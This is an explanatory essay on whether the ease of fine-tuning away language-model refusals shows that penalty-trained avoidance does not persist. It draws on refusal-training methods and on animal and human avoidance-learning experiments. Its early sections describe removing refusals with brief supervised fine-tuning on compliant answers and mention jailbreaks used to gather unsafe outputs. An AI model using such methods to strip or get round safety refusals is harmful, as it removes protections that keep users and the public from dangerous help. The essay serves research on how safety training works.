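# Does easy removal of refusals by fine-tuning show that penalty-trained avoidance does not persist?

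## The argument and the terms it needs

Avoidance learning is the process by which animals and people learn to act in ways that prevent something unpleasant. Psychologists have studied it since the early days of their field, partly because avoidance can continue long after the danger has gone. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, behave in an outwardly similar way. Their developers train them to decline requests for harmful help, such as help with a weapon or a fraud, partly by giving low scores to answers that provide it. Declining such a request is called a refusal, and answering it is called compliance.

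Since penalties can leave animals with lasting avoidance, one might expect them to leave language models with lasting refusals. Yet the refusals come off easily. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training that raises the probability of outputs that somebody supplies, with no reward involved, and a short run of it on examples of compliance is enough. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), which tried this on a Llama 3 model, confirms that the method is "very effective in disabling refusal". The result invites an argument:

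1. Animals that have learned to avoid a danger can go on avoiding it long after the danger has gone.
2. Developers trained refusals into language models partly by penalising compliance, so refusing is avoidance of the same kind.
3. Brief fine-tuning on examples of compliance removes the refusals.
4. If penalty-trained avoidance persisted in language models as it does in animals, brief fine-tuning would not remove it.
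5. So penalty-trained avoidance does not persist in language models, and the analogy with animals fails.

The reply is to reject step 4. An animal that avoids a place can find out that it is now safe only by going there, which its avoidance prevents. SFT removes this obstacle by supplying the compliant answers, and training raises their probability whether or not the model would ever have produced them. In the Llama experiment, the answers came from another model, Mistral 7B Instruct, which has a low refusal rate. The ease of removal is therefore weak evidence about how long the refusals would have lasted if the model had needed to come up with compliant answers by itself.

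This reply shows only that we cannot infer from the easy removal of refusals that penalty-trained avoidance does not persist. It gives no reason to think that refusals would last under some other kind of training. That claim would need support from experiments in which the model has to produce compliance on its own.

Nobody appears to have published the whole argument or the whole reply. The version above combines premises from research on animals and anxious patients with premises from research on training language models. In the closest published work, *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models*, Lee (2025) compares refusals to learned helplessness. An animal in that state has experienced so many unpleasant events it couldn't control that it stops trying, even when trying would help. In avoidance, by contrast, the animal keeps acting because its action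 works. Lee studied a single conversation of 86 turns and makes no causal claims, so the paper is weak evidence for either side.

### Why avoidance can outlast the danger

Moutoussis, Shahar and colleagues (2018), in *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies*, describe a patient they call Susie, who stayed out of coffee shops because she expected people there to mock her clothes. Staying out is an avoidance response, an action that prevents an expected bad outcome and so also prevents the person from finding out whether it would still occur. Even if nobody in the coffee shop would mock her, Susie could not learn this by staying away, because nobody there would mock her while she was absent whether or not her fear was correct.

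Two more terms describe how such a habit might end. Extinction is the decline of a learned response after the outcome that trained it has stopped. Response prevention means blocking the avoidance response so that the subject meets the feared situation; for Susie, it would mean sitting in the coffee shop with no way to slip out. Krypotos, Effting and colleagues (2015) explain in their review, *Avoidance learning*, why extinction can fail where response prevention works. In a classic experiment, dogs kept jumping a barrier at the sound of a buzzer after the experimenters had permanently switched off the shocks. On one influential account, a dog that jumps never learns what would have happened if it had stayed, so it keeps expecting a shock. Blocking the jump lets the dog learn that no shock follows the buzzer.

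A simple formula makes the point exact. In *Computational perspectives on human fear and anxiety* each action has a value, which is the learner's running estimate of how well the action turns out. After each attempt the value moves part of the way towards what happened:

new value = old value + α × (outcome − old value)

The learning rate, α, lies between 0 and 1. Suppose α is 0.2, entering a coffee shop has a value of −10 for Susie, and an uneventful visit counts as 0. One visit raises the value to −8, and a second raises it to −6.4. A year without visits leaves it at −10, because the formula changes only the value of the action the learner took. The sampling bottleneck is this limit on learning, which arises when a learner rarely or never takes the action whose value it needs to discover.

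The same review distinguishes active avoidance, in which the animal must do something to prevent the harm, from passive avoidance, in which it must refrain from doing something. The dogs' jumping is active avoidance. A rat that stays in a lit box because it was shocked in the adjoining dark one is avoiding passively. A refusal is closer to the rat's case because, although the model writes something, it avoids the low score by leaving out the answer. Evidence about jumping dogs may therefore not apply directly to refusals.

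The first premise also needs qualifying. Moutoussis and colleagues write that "avoidance blocks learning", but they also argue that it cannot do so for ever, because animals avoid imperfectly. A rodent that jumps a little late finds that nothing happens, so next time it can jump later still, and over many trials the avoidance wanes. On their analysis, avoidance can greatly slow the loss of a false belief, but something else must explain a belief that never fades. Missing information is also not the only possible explanation for the slowness. *Measuring maladaptive avoidance* points out that animals sometimes keep avoiding after their fear has gone, perhaps from habit. *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats* reports that past avoidance did not alter how the animals later learned that a signal had become harmless. Avoidance does persist in animals, but to varying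 degrees and probably for several reasons. If habit accounts for much of it, the reply has explained only part of the persistence seen in animals.

### How developers train refusals

The second premise is about penalties, but developers teach refusals in at least three ways, and only one closely resembles shocking an animal for something it did.

The simplest method is demonstration. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes the usual recipe, which is to run SFT on a mix of ordinary questions with good answers and some harmful requests, each paired with a polite refusal. The training measures how improbable each successive word of the supplied answer is under the model, and adjusts the model to make those words more probable. It never scores the model's own behaviour. Compliance becomes rarer only because the probabilities of all possible answers must sum to one, so making refusal more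 probable leaves less probability for the other answers. By an earlier estimate that the paper cites, a training set in which about 5% of the examples are refusals is often enough to produce safe responses to about 95% of harmful requests. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) calls this method "pure imitation learning". A model that learned to refuse purely in this way was never penalised for complying, so the second premise is false for it. It would also be unsurprising if further demonstrations could undo this training.

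Developers also use preference comparisons, which are pairs of answers to the same prompt with one marked as better. In the safety data for Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the preferred answer to a harmful prompt is safe and the rejected one is unsafe. For a harmless prompt, the rejected answer is a needless refusal, so the data discourage both compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. Nvidia took the answers from five openly available models and obtained some of the unsafe ones with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get round a model's refusals. One way to use such pairs is direct preference optimization, which trains the model directly on them to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. This resembles a penalty on the rejected answer, but the model being trained may never have written that answer.

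The other use of the pairs, chosen for Nemotron, is to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *RISA* (2026), which surveys these methods, notes that OpenAI's InstructGPT combined it with demonstrations. The survey also covers Safe RLHF, which keeps the penalty separate. One model scores helpfulness, another scores harm, and training maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on harm. The comparison with the shocked animal fits best here, since the model produces a harmful answer and a bad score follows.

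The aim of the training has also changed. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI used refusal training for o3 but "safe-completion" training for GPT-5 Thinking, which focuses more on whether the output is safe than on whether the model refuses. Since developers mix their methods, an outsider who sees a chat model lose its refusals cannot tell how much of the lost behaviour came from penalties.

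### Where the training data come from

A policy is the set of probabilities with which a learner chooses its actions or a model chooses its outputs. Sampling from a model means having it write an answer according to those probabilities. A model's compliance rate on a prompt, written p, is the share of its sampled answers that comply. Entropy measures how varied the outputs are, and it is near zero when the model almost always gives the same one.

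In *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training, Lambert distinguishes SFT from reinforcement learning by where the samples come from. SFT takes them from a fixed dataset or a separate teacher model, whereas reinforcement learning takes them from the model being trained. On-policy training uses outputs that the current model produced, each scored by a reward. One widely used version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), scores several answers to the same prompt against their average. Off-policy data are training outputs from a source other than the current model, such as written demonstrations.

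SFT on compliant answers written by another model is off-policy in this sense, but the term can mislead. Off-policy reinforcement learning also learns from actions that somebody else chose, but it uses the rewards those actions earned, and SFT has no rewards. Susie's recovery illustrates the difference. In therapy she stood out of sight outside a coffee shop for an hour and wrote down what the customers were wearing. Most were casually dressed and came to no harm, and this alone gave her the courage to start going in. Like an off-policy reinforcement learner, she learned from other people's behaviour and how it turned out for them. An SFT learner in her position would receive only the record that people went in, and it would copy them even if every customer had been mocked.

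So the fine-tuning that removes refusals provides no information that the penalty has ended. It changes the behaviour without testing any expectation of a penalty.

### What reinforcement can reach

Some of the interest in this question comes from shard theory, a research programme on how learners acquire values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, attributes the theory to Quintin Pope and Alex Turner. They treat human values as "shards", influences on decisions that past reinforcement has built and particular contexts activate. When someone feels rewarded by a friend's smile, the thoughts that led there, such as deciding to meet the friend, grow stronger and come up more readily in similar situations. The overview *Shard Theory* extends the account to artificial learners and describes its goal as explaining how the reinforcement schedule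 relates to the resulting values. Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* says that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". Rewarding a system for picking up rubbish strengthens whatever computations led it to notice the rubbish and put it away but, on this view, does not give the system reward as a goal.

A reward that a learner never receives therefore cannot shape it. If a model never complies, a high reward for compliance has no effect, and whatever its early training built stays in place. This is why what a learner samples matters so much in shard theory. The theory remains a conjecture, particularly about people, but the point about sampling does not depend on it, because in on-policy training a model by definition learns only from what it has produced. The language of reinforcement fits SFT poorly, since SFT changes a model without any reward.

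### Three tests of persistence

To call avoidance persistent is to claim that it survives some change, and it is easy to run three different changes together.

An experimenter can remove the penalty and change nothing else, as in the dog experiments. The equivalent for a model would be training that scores refusals and compliant answers equally. Such training gives the model no reason to switch, even if it sometimes complies. Animals usually have a slight reason to switch because jumping a barrier takes effort, and Moutoussis and colleagues include that small effort in their account of the task. Avoidance may be especially persistent when it takes almost no effort, as *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans* suggests of people who need only click a button to avoid a shock. A model likewise gives up almost nothing by refusing when compliance scores no higher.

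Rewarding compliant answers is a harder test of whether avoidance persists, because the reward can reinforce compliance. But it can do so only after the model writes at least one compliant answer, and a model that almost never complies may train for a long time without writing one.

The experimenter can also supply the alternative, as SFT does. The nearest equivalent in animals is response prevention, because it forces the animal into the situation it would have avoided. It is not an exact match, because the animal meets a harmless outcome and can revise what it expects, while the model gets only text to imitate and no outcome.

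Set out like this, the argument compares animals whose penalty somebody lifted with models to which somebody supplied the alternative. Response prevention typically reduces later avoidance in animals too, as Krypotos and colleagues report, so a like-for-like comparison might show much less of a gap. Whether it does depends on the details of each experiment, and four questions bring out the ones that matter:

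1. Who chooses what the learner samples, the learner itself or somebody else?
2. How often does the learner try the alternative?
3. What earns a reward, and does anything still earn a penalty?
4. Does the avoidance last, and for how long?

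## Dogs and people who keep avoiding a shock that no longer comes

The dogs that kept jumping after the shocks had ended were in an experiment that Richard Solomon, Leon Kamin and Lyman Wynne published in 1953. They used a shuttle box, which has two compartments separated by a barrier that a dog can jump over. A buzzer warned of a strong electric shock, which the dog could avoid by jumping into the other compartment in time.

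After turning off the shocks, the experimenters kept sounding the buzzer, which Krypotos and colleagues point out normally reduces fear. The dogs were free to jump or stay, and they rarely stayed, even though neither choice led to a reward or a shock any longer.

That is what we would expect if the dogs never found out that staying had become safe. But a dog that always jumps would look the same if it had formed a habit or liked the relief of getting away. An experimenter has to interfere with the jumping to tell these explanations apart.

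### Blocking the jump and punishing it

Solomon's group blocked the jump with a sheet of glass, so a dog had to stay where it was when the buzzer sounded, and no shock followed. If the dogs had kept jumping only because they didn't know the shocks had ended, they should have stopped once the glass was gone. In *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans*, Bram Vervliet and Ellen Indekeu recount the experiment and write that the jumping died out "only in 7 out of 9 dogs". "Only" is an odd word for most of the dogs, and the figure may be a slip for seven dogs that kept jumping and two that stopped. The two readings support opposite conclusions, so I would not use this number as evidence for either.

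Later experiments with rats and milder shocks are more useful. According to Vervliet and Indekeu, avoidance died out faster in rats whose response had first been blocked than in rats that had shock-free trials with the response still available. Both groups met the warning signal without a shock, but only the blocked rats had to stay and see what happened. This is good evidence that missing information causes some of the persistence, but it can't be the whole cause, because the blocked rats did not stop at once when they could respond again. In the early studies, researchers counted the trials until a rat stopped but did not report how often the rats responded on the first few. Vervliet and Indekeu infer that the avoidance came back before it faded.

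In a newer experiment by Bravo-Rivera and colleagues, which they also describe, the avoidance came back. Hungry rats could press a lever for food and risk a shock, or jump onto a platform where they were safe but had nothing to eat. The experimenters then took away both the platform and the shocks. The rats froze more than before at first, but stopped over time. When the experimenters put the platform back, the rats returned to it, although there were no shocks and they couldn't get food while standing there.

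One could object that these rats had learned only that the cage was safe *without* a platform. Putting the platform back recreated the situation in which the shocks used to come, so a cautious rat might still expect them. The same objection applies to a dog after the glass is removed. Blocking an avoidance response forces the animal to find out what happens when it stays put, but under different conditions from those in which it will later have to choose.

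Solomon's group also tried shocking the dogs for jumping. In *Punishment*, a review of how punishment affects different kinds of behaviour, Solomon (1964) reports that this often backfires, even though the dog finds out that jumping no longer keeps it safe. If an animal has learned a response to avoid a shock and is then punished for it with the same shock, it at first responds more strongly. After several punishments the response may weaken, "but not always".

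Solomon describes a rat experiment by Carlsmith that may help explain this. Carlsmith trained some rats to run to avoid a shock and others to run to avoid a loud horn. He then punished them for running, with either the stimulus they had learned to avoid or the other one. The rats stopped running sooner when the punishment was the unfamiliar one. Perhaps a rat that receives the familiar shock takes it as a sign that the old danger is back, and responds by running, as it learned to do. If so, more information does not always weaken avoidance, because the animal can misread it.

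### Relief or expectation

The best-known explanation of avoidance is Orval Mowrer's two-factor theory. Most experimental psychologists of his time would not explain an action by an event that had not happened, so the absence of a shock could not count as the reward for jumping. Mowrer looked for something the dog did experience. The first factor is the fear the dog learns when a shock follows the buzzer. The second is the relief it feels when it jumps and gets away from the buzzer. In this theory, the relief rewards the jump, and the absence of a shock is a by-product.

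If this theory were complete, the dog should eventually stop jumping. Each time it jumps successfully, it hears the buzzer and gets no shock, so its fear should fade and its relief should shrink too. But Solomon's dogs did not stop, and Krypotos and colleagues count this among the strongest criticisms of the theory.

Solomon and Wynne offered a defence in 1954. A practised dog jumps so soon after the buzzer starts that it hardly has time to become afraid, and they argued that fear cannot be extinguished if it is never properly aroused. They called this the conservation of anxiety. They also suspected that fear learned from very intense shocks never disappears completely. Conservation of anxiety is a kind of sampling problem, because the dog leaves before it has heard enough of the buzzer to learn anything, whereas a partly permanent fear would survive any amount of sampling.

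Other findings also counted against Mowrer's theory. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 10 Summary*, from a textbook on learning, notes that animals learn to avoid shocks even without a warning signal, and that how strongly they avoid does not depend on how frightened they look. Defenders replied that the passage of time can serve as a signal, and that fear is better understood as an inner state or expectation than as trembling or freezing. But defining fear as the expectation of a shock brings two-factor theory close to its main rival.

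The rival theory, which Martin Seligman and James Johnston proposed in 1973, does not use relief to explain avoidance. In their theory, the dog prefers no shock to a shock, and it expects no shock if it jumps and a shock if it stays. After the experimenters switch off the shocks, every jump confirms the first expectation. The second is now false, but the dog could discover this only by staying.

This is the sampling account in its clearest form. It predicts that a dog that never fails to jump will go on jumping, frightened or not. It also predicts that making the dog stay will weaken the habit, and that the dog will stop jumping if it stays often enough without a shock. The results with blocked rats partly fit, since blocking helped but did not end the avoidance immediately. The results of punishment fit less well. A shock for jumping contradicts the animal's expectation that jumping is safe,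 so the animal should jump less from the start, but Solomon reports that it at first responds more strongly. Fear explains this better, because a new shock frightens the animal, and it has learned to jump when frightened.

A reinforcement learning model called the actor-critic can also repair Mowrer's idea. The critic estimates how good or bad the present situation is, and the actor stores how strongly the learner prefers each action. After each action, both change in proportion to the surprise, the difference between the outcome and the critic's prediction.

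Suppose the buzzer has a value of −10 for a dog and the far side of the box is worth 0. Let the critic's learning rate be 0.2, as in Susie's case, and the actor's 0.1. The first jump takes the dog from −10 to 0, a pleasant surprise of 10. The buzzer's value rises to −8, and the preference for jumping grows by 1. The second jump brings a surprise of 8, so the buzzer's value rises to −6.4 and the preference grows by another 0.8. After 20 jumps the buzzer's value is about −0.1 and the fear is almost gone, but the preference for jumping has grown by a total of 4.9. From then on almost nothing surprises the dog, so its preferences barely change.

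Mowrer expected a response to die out once it no longer brought relief. In the actor-critic, the response stops getting stronger but doesn't weaken. This can explain why dogs jump calmly for a very long time, but it creates a problem for the sampling account. Once the buzzer's value is close to 0, a dog that happens to stay and receives no shock isn't surprised either. Staying therefore doesn't become more likely relative to jumping, and the dog can learn that it is safe without changing what it does. Something else, such as the effort of the jump, would have to make the dog favor staying.

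Some independent evidence supports the idea that avoidance brings its own reward. In some experiments, a light or sound follows a successful response and marks a period of safety. *Using signals associated with safety in avoidance learning* starts from the observation that avoidance can die out faster when experimenters remove these signals. The paper's simulations suggest that a safety signal rewards avoidance because the animal has learned to associate the signal with safety. An animal could then keep getting small rewards for avoiding after the danger had passed. This evidence comes from a model, so it shows only that the explanation can work.

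### People with a button

In people, experimenters can measure expectations as well as behavior. In 2009, Peter Lovibond and colleagues tested whether avoiding a shock preserves the false belief that it is still coming. Participants learned that a signal meant an electric shock and that pressing a button cancelled it. The experimenters then stopped the shocks, leaving the button available to only one group. Finally, both groups saw the signal without the button. The group that had kept the button still expected a shock, and their skin responses showed that they were still anxious. The other group expected a shock much less.

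The researchers called this effect protection from extinction. It slightly refines the sampling account. Both groups saw the signal and received no shock, so in one sense both had the evidence. But the people with a button could attribute the missing shock to pressing it, so they couldn't tell whether the danger had gone or the button was working.

*A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats* concerns avoidance that came before extinction, whereas Lovibond's participants could avoid while the experimenters were presenting the harmless signal. The two results are compatible because an animal may learn normally once it has stopped avoiding and still learn very little while it is avoiding.

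Vervliet and Indekeu asked what people do after they have had the chance to find out that the signal is harmless. They ran two experiments, each with 20 young adults. The participants looked at a picture of an office in which a desk lamp turned blue or yellow. The experimenters told them that blue meant a shock and yellow meant none, and set the shock at a level that each person found uncomfortable but not painful. The first experiment then went through these stages:

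| Stage | Trials with each colour | Button on the screen | Shock after blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning the signal | 2 | No | Yes |
| Learning to avoid | 8 | Yes | Only if the person did not click |
| Response prevention | 8 or 12 | No | No |
| Test of avoidance | 4 | Yes | No |
| Final test of fear | 4 | No | No |

While people were learning to avoid the shock, they rated the blue lamp as less and less dangerous. As soon as the button disappeared, their ratings returned to about the level from before they had it. Eight trials with the button had made them feel safer without changing what they thought the lamp meant. This fits the two expectations well, but it is weaker evidence than Lovibond's because the belief was still true at that stage, since anyone who failed to click got a shock.

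The ratings then fell over the trials without a button or shocks. When the button came back, people clicked it again, though less often than before and mostly for the blue lamp.

In the second experiment, Vervliet and Indekeu addressed the objection about changed circumstances by leaving the button on the screen throughout response prevention and asking people not to click it. Before the test, they told people they could click again. Some clicking still came back, but it fell further than in the first experiment, which suggests that the button's disappearance there had limited what people learned.

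At the end of response prevention, people in both experiments still rated the blue lamp as more dangerous than the yellow one, and their skin responses still differed between the two colours. Some of those who clicked may simply have believed that a shock was possible. The results therefore don't quite show that people went on avoiding after they had learned that the lamp was safe, although the paper's title suggests this. The test was also short, with only four blue lamps. Every participant went through response prevention, so without a comparison group we can't tell how much of the fall in clicking was due to it.

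Participants also lost nothing by clicking, so even a small remaining doubt made it sensible. Some clicked for the yellow lamp as well, which is hard to explain by a lack of opportunity to learn, because the experimenters had told them that yellow was safe and no shock had ever followed it. People with higher scores on an anxiety questionnaire clicked for yellow more often (the correlation was 0.35), and this link disappeared after response prevention.

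One further result again suggests protection from extinction. After the test, the experimenters took the button away again or, in the second experiment, forbade its use. People then rated the blue lamp as more dangerous than they had at the end of response prevention, even though there had been no shocks in between. Having the button back for a few trials seems to have revived some of the old belief. In the second experiment, the rise was clear among people who had had 8 trials of response prevention, but not among those who had had 12. With about ten people in each group, this is only weak evidence that more exposure would have prevented the rise.

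### Avoidance that fades without help

If animals keep avoiding because they do not try the alternative, avoidance should fade quickly wherever trying it is easy. An experiment whose abstract appears on Behaviorist Book Club fits this prediction. Three rats had learned to press a bar to hold off shocks. On one schedule, a shock came every 5 seconds until the rat pressed, and each press prevented shocks for 20 seconds. When the experimenters removed the shocks, the rats stopped pressing within a single four-hour session. The same thing happened on the two other schedules.

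These rats could discover that the shocks had stopped much more easily than Solomon's dogs could. Any pause of more than 20 seconds would show them, and a rat that rests, grooms or gets distracted will pause that long many times. A dog in the shuttle box had one chance to find out per buzzer, and only if it didn't jump, when it had learned to jump promptly and well. The rats took longer to stop on the schedule that included a warning noise, perhaps because the noise prompted them to press and so left fewer accidental pauses. That explanation is my interpretation, and three rats are very few. The shocks were presumably also milder than those Solomon used, which could explain part of the difference between the rats and the dogs.

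Differences between strains of rat fit the same pattern. Sprague-Dawley rats, a common laboratory strain, tend to avoid less at the start of each session than they did at the end of the one before. Wistar-Kyoto rats, which are more prone to anxious behaviour, show no such drop, and their avoidance also takes longer to fade. Sprague-Dawley rats may stop sooner because their slow start gives them a few unplanned trials in which they don't respond and so learn that no shock comes. But the strains differ in many other ways, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

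These cases agree with Moutoussis and colleagues' point about animals that jump a little too late. Avoidance prevents learning only to the extent that it is reliable. The rats on the bar-pressing schedules sometimes failed to press, and those lapses were enough for them to learn that the shock no longer came, without anyone forcing them to find out.

### Staying away from something good

All these experiments concern active avoidance, but a refusal is closer to passive avoidance. Solomon's review covers many passive-avoidance experiments, in which an animal first learned to do something for a reward, such as running down an alley for food, and then received a shock for doing it.

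The outcome depended heavily on the strength of the shock. At about 0.1 milliamperes, the shock only got the animal's attention. As experimenters raised it to 4 milliamperes, the animals at first stopped temporarily and recovered fully, then recovered only partially, and finally stopped completely and never visibly recovered. Solomon says that calling punishment simply effective or ineffective is to "oversimplify irresponsibly". We therefore can't say whether penalties produce lasting avoidance without specifying how strong they are.

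The learning formula from the previous section suggests that having more to unlearn can be only a small part of why avoidance lasts longer after a stronger shock. With a learning rate of 0.2, an action valued at −10 needs 11 uneventful attempts before its value rises above −1, and an action valued at −100 needs 21. A penalty ten times as bad takes only about twice as many attempts to unlearn, and both numbers are small. In this simple model, avoidance becomes permanent when the animal stops trying the action altogether, and a severe penalty matters mainly because it makes the animal stop. Solomon and Wynne may instead have been right that some of the fear caused by intense shocks can't be unlearned, a possibility the formula leaves out.

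How long avoidance lasts also depends on what else the animal can do. Solomon describes an experiment by Whiting and Mowrer in which animals learned one route to food and were then punished for taking it. After they stopped using it, the experimenters gave them a new route to the food, and they never took the old one again. Solomon adds that even very weak punishment can have long-lasting effects under such conditions. But in most of the experiments where punishment worked only temporarily, the animal had no other way to get what it wanted, so it had to risk punishment or go hungry.

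This fits the sampling account. A hungry animal with no alternative eventually goes back and finds out if the shock has gone, while an animal with a good alternative has no reason to go back. Another case in the review fits less well. Solomon's laboratory raised puppies that were swatted with a newspaper for eating horsemeat and rewarded for eating pellets. When horsemeat was the only food on offer, they would starve to death rather than eat it. Solomon calls these preliminary observations and gives no numbers. If they are right, a mild penalty combined with a rewarded alternative can produce avoidance that persists after the alternative is gone, even when the animal starves as a result.

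The puppies are a better comparison for a language model than the dogs in the shuttle box, because reinforcement learning from human feedback penalises the harmful answer and rewards a refusal in its place. In animals, that combination seems to favour lasting avoidance.

### How much missing information explains

The evidence is strongest for beliefs. Lovibond's participants who had a button kept expecting a shock because they could believe the button had prevented it, while those without a button mostly stopped expecting one. Nothing else differed between the groups, so here we can say that avoidance caused the false belief to last.

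It is less clear how much missing information explains persistent avoidance behaviour. Rats that were blocked from avoiding gave up sooner, so missing information caused some of their persistence. But avoidance also came back after response prevention, both in rats that gave up food to avoid and in people who gave up nothing. Missing information probably explains part of that return too, because the subjects kept some of their fear or had learned about safety only in altered circumstances. Relief, habit and how little a precaution requires could account for the rest. We can't estimate the share of each cause from these experiments. It would help most to test for avoidance after fear had been fully extinguished in an unchanged situation, which none of them did.

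For the reply to the fine-tuning argument to work, missing information only has to be a large enough cause of persistence that supplying it would make a difference, even if other causes contribute. The results from the blocked rats and Lovibond's participants support this. A critic can still object that animals sometimes keep avoiding even after being made to try the alternative. If models never did, that would be a real difference between models and animals. Whether they do depends on exactly what fine-tuning supplies, which differs somewhat from what a glass barrier supplies to a dog.

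## Learners who give up on a good option after early bad luck

Fear, relief and habit may all keep a dog jumping, and an experimenter can't easily remove them to test the effect of missing information alone. It is easier to imagine a learner that has no feelings or habits and only estimates how much reward each option gives. If such a learner abandons a good option and never returns to it, then missing information can make avoidance last without fear, relief or habit.

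Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, described this possibility and called it the hot stove effect, as when an animal burns itself once and then avoids every stove, including cold ones. People and organisations often seem averse to risk and resistant to change. Denrell and March suggested that ordinary learning could produce this behaviour without the natural caution usually used to explain it, because learners repeat what has worked and so stop collecting information about options that began badly.

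Denrell explains in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* why the mistakes that persist are pessimistic. A learner that overestimates an option chooses it again and lowers its estimate after disappointing results, but a learner that underestimates an option avoids it, so the estimate stays wrong. The expectancy theory gives the same explanation for why the dog keeps jumping after the shocks stop, though Denrell's account doesn't require a shock.

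### One bad payoff

Suppose a risky option gives a reward of +4 or −2 with equal chance, averaging +1, and a safe option always gives 0. The learner takes the risky option only if its last reward from that option was positive. After its first −2, it switches to the safe option and never goes back, even though always choosing the risky option would give it a higher average reward.

Now let the learner try the rejected option occasionally, with probability e in each round. Call F the long-run share of rounds in which it favours the risky option. In those rounds it takes the option and gets −2 half the time, so it turns away in F/2 of all rounds. In the remaining rounds it tries the option with probability e and gets +4 half the time, so it turns back in (1 − F)e/2 of all rounds. In the long run these two must balance:

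F/2 = (1 − F)e/2, which gives F = e/(1 + e)

At e = 0.01, the learner favours the better option in about 1% of rounds. It earns roughly 0.02 per round, when it could have averaged 1. At e = 0.1, it tries the rejected option ten times as often but still favours the better option in only 9% of rounds.

A learner can permanently abandon the better option even with a perfect memory. The forgetful learner remembers only the last payoff, so even at e = 1, when it takes the risky option every round, it favours that option only half the time. A learner with a perfect memory instead averages all the payoffs it has received from the risky option, and drops the option for good if the average falls below 0. Call the chance that this ever happens q. Half the time the first payoff is −2 and the learner drops the option at once. Otherwise it starts with +4, and its total must fall by a net 2 three times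 to get below 0, each time with the same chance q. So q = 1/2 + q³/2, which gives q ≈ 0.62. About 62% of these learners therefore abandon the better option. The others keep it, and their estimates approach the true value of +1.

Occasional tries help this learner more because it adds each new payoff to its record. After dropping the option, it needs a little over three tries on average to bring the option's recorded mean payoff back to 0 or above. At e = 0.01, those tries take more than 300 rounds.

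Finally, suppose the learner also sees what the risky option would have paid in the rounds when it chose the safe one. Its average for the risky option then approaches +1 whichever option it chooses, and it settles on the risky option. The payoffs and the way it chooses are the same as before, so the lasting avoidance came entirely from not seeing the risky option's payoffs in those rounds.

Denrell extends the argument to learners who use an option less without giving it up. A shopkeeper might test a product that earns 1 per unit on average. If her first ten units earn nothing, she might order only two more. Even if those two earn the usual amount, her average rises only to 0.17. If the first ten had earned 2 each, she might have ordered twenty more, and if those had earned the usual amount, her average would have fallen to 1.33. Her estimate ends up much closer to the true average after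 good luck than after bad luck. The same imbalance can arise when a language model learns from its own answers, because answers it rarely writes rarely contribute to the training.

The example is only arithmetic, and people may not behave like the learner in it. *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (Rich and Gureckis, 2015) reports that the effect with a single uncertain option has been "surprisingly difficult to produce in laboratory settings". It also cites evidence that people seek out information in simple decision tasks. Perhaps people in such experiments try the rejected option often enough to correct their mistake. False beliefs that an option is bad have been easier to find when people have to learn about many options at once.

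### Good beans that nobody eats

In *Attitude Formation Through Exploration*, Fazio, Eiser and Shook (2004) had people play a computer game with beans that varied in shape, from round to oblong, and in number of speckles. Eating a good bean added 10 units of energy and eating a bad one removed 10. No simple rule separated the two, so players had to learn which combinations of shape and speckle number were good. They saw each of 36 beans three times and found out a bean's effect only if they ate it. Afterwards, they sorted beans into good and bad without feedback.

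In the first experiment, 88 students correctly classified 77% of the bad beans but only 61% of the good ones. As the game went on, they ate fewer and fewer of the bad beans, but they kept avoiding good beans about as often as before.

Fazio and colleagues tested whether people learn bad beans better because bad outcomes are more memorable. They ran a version with points in place of energy and analysed the results of 208 students. One group found out a bean's value only if they accepted it, while the other also saw what each rejected bean would have done to their score. The first group knew the bad beans better than the good ones, but the second knew both equally well. If bad outcomes were simply more memorable, both groups should have shown the gap. Overall accuracy was about the same in both, so the extra feedback mainly changed which mistakes people made.

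Another experiment planted the false beliefs. Each of 75 students read a note, supposedly from a successful earlier player, about round beans with few speckles. Some read that these beans were good and others that they were bad, and either claim could be wrong. Players who wrongly believed the beans were good ate them, lost energy and soon stopped. By the fourth encounter they avoided the beans as often as players who had received a correct warning. Players who wrongly believed the beans were bad were less likely to eat them at the first encounter, and this hardly changed over 15 encounters. In the final test they did far worse on these beans than any other group.

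This is unusually clean evidence that avoidance can last without a penalty, because the avoided beans would have given these players energy every time. But missing information doesn't fully explain the avoidance here either. Some players seem to have simply trusted the note, since it still affected players' final answers after the researchers accounted for how often they had eaten the beans. In an earlier version with a milder note, the pattern appeared only among players who had acted on the advice at their first two opportunities.

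The size of the reward also affected how much people explored. In a version with 137 students, good beans were worth +10 and bad ones −2 for one group, and +2 and −10 for the other. The first group accepted 73% of the beans and the second 63%. The first group also showed a smaller gap between what they knew about bad beans and good ones, though the gap remained. A bigger reward can therefore weaken avoidance by making the learner more willing to take a chance. However, these players knew roughly what was at stake because the experimenters had told them to accept all six beans in a practice round. A bigger reward could not have had this effect if they had never seen or heard about it.

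Players may well have disliked losing points, so the game doesn't rule out emotion as an explanation. Fazio and colleagues describe a simulation that does, because its learner was a small neural network that felt no fear of bad beans and no relief at avoiding them. Fazio, Eiser and two other researchers trained the network, a program that learns by adjusting the connections between simple units, on the same 36 beans. When it learned from every bean, it made no errors. When it learned only from beans it rated highly enough to "eat", it still identified the bad beans almost perfectly but recognised only 70% of the good ones.

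### A rule that never seems to fail

The bean players would have learned what they were missing if they had tried a few more times. But Rich and Gureckis studied what they call learning traps, which are false beliefs that remain stable even after extensive experience. In their 2015 experiment, 101 people recruited online played beekeepers who could collect honey from a hive or leave it alone. The bees differed in their legs, body pattern, wings and antennae, which made 16 varieties. Only two of these features mattered, and only one combination of them was dangerous, which for one player might have been striped bees with double wings. Collecting from a friendly hive paid 2 cents, and collecting from a dangerous one cost 10. Each variety came up four times.

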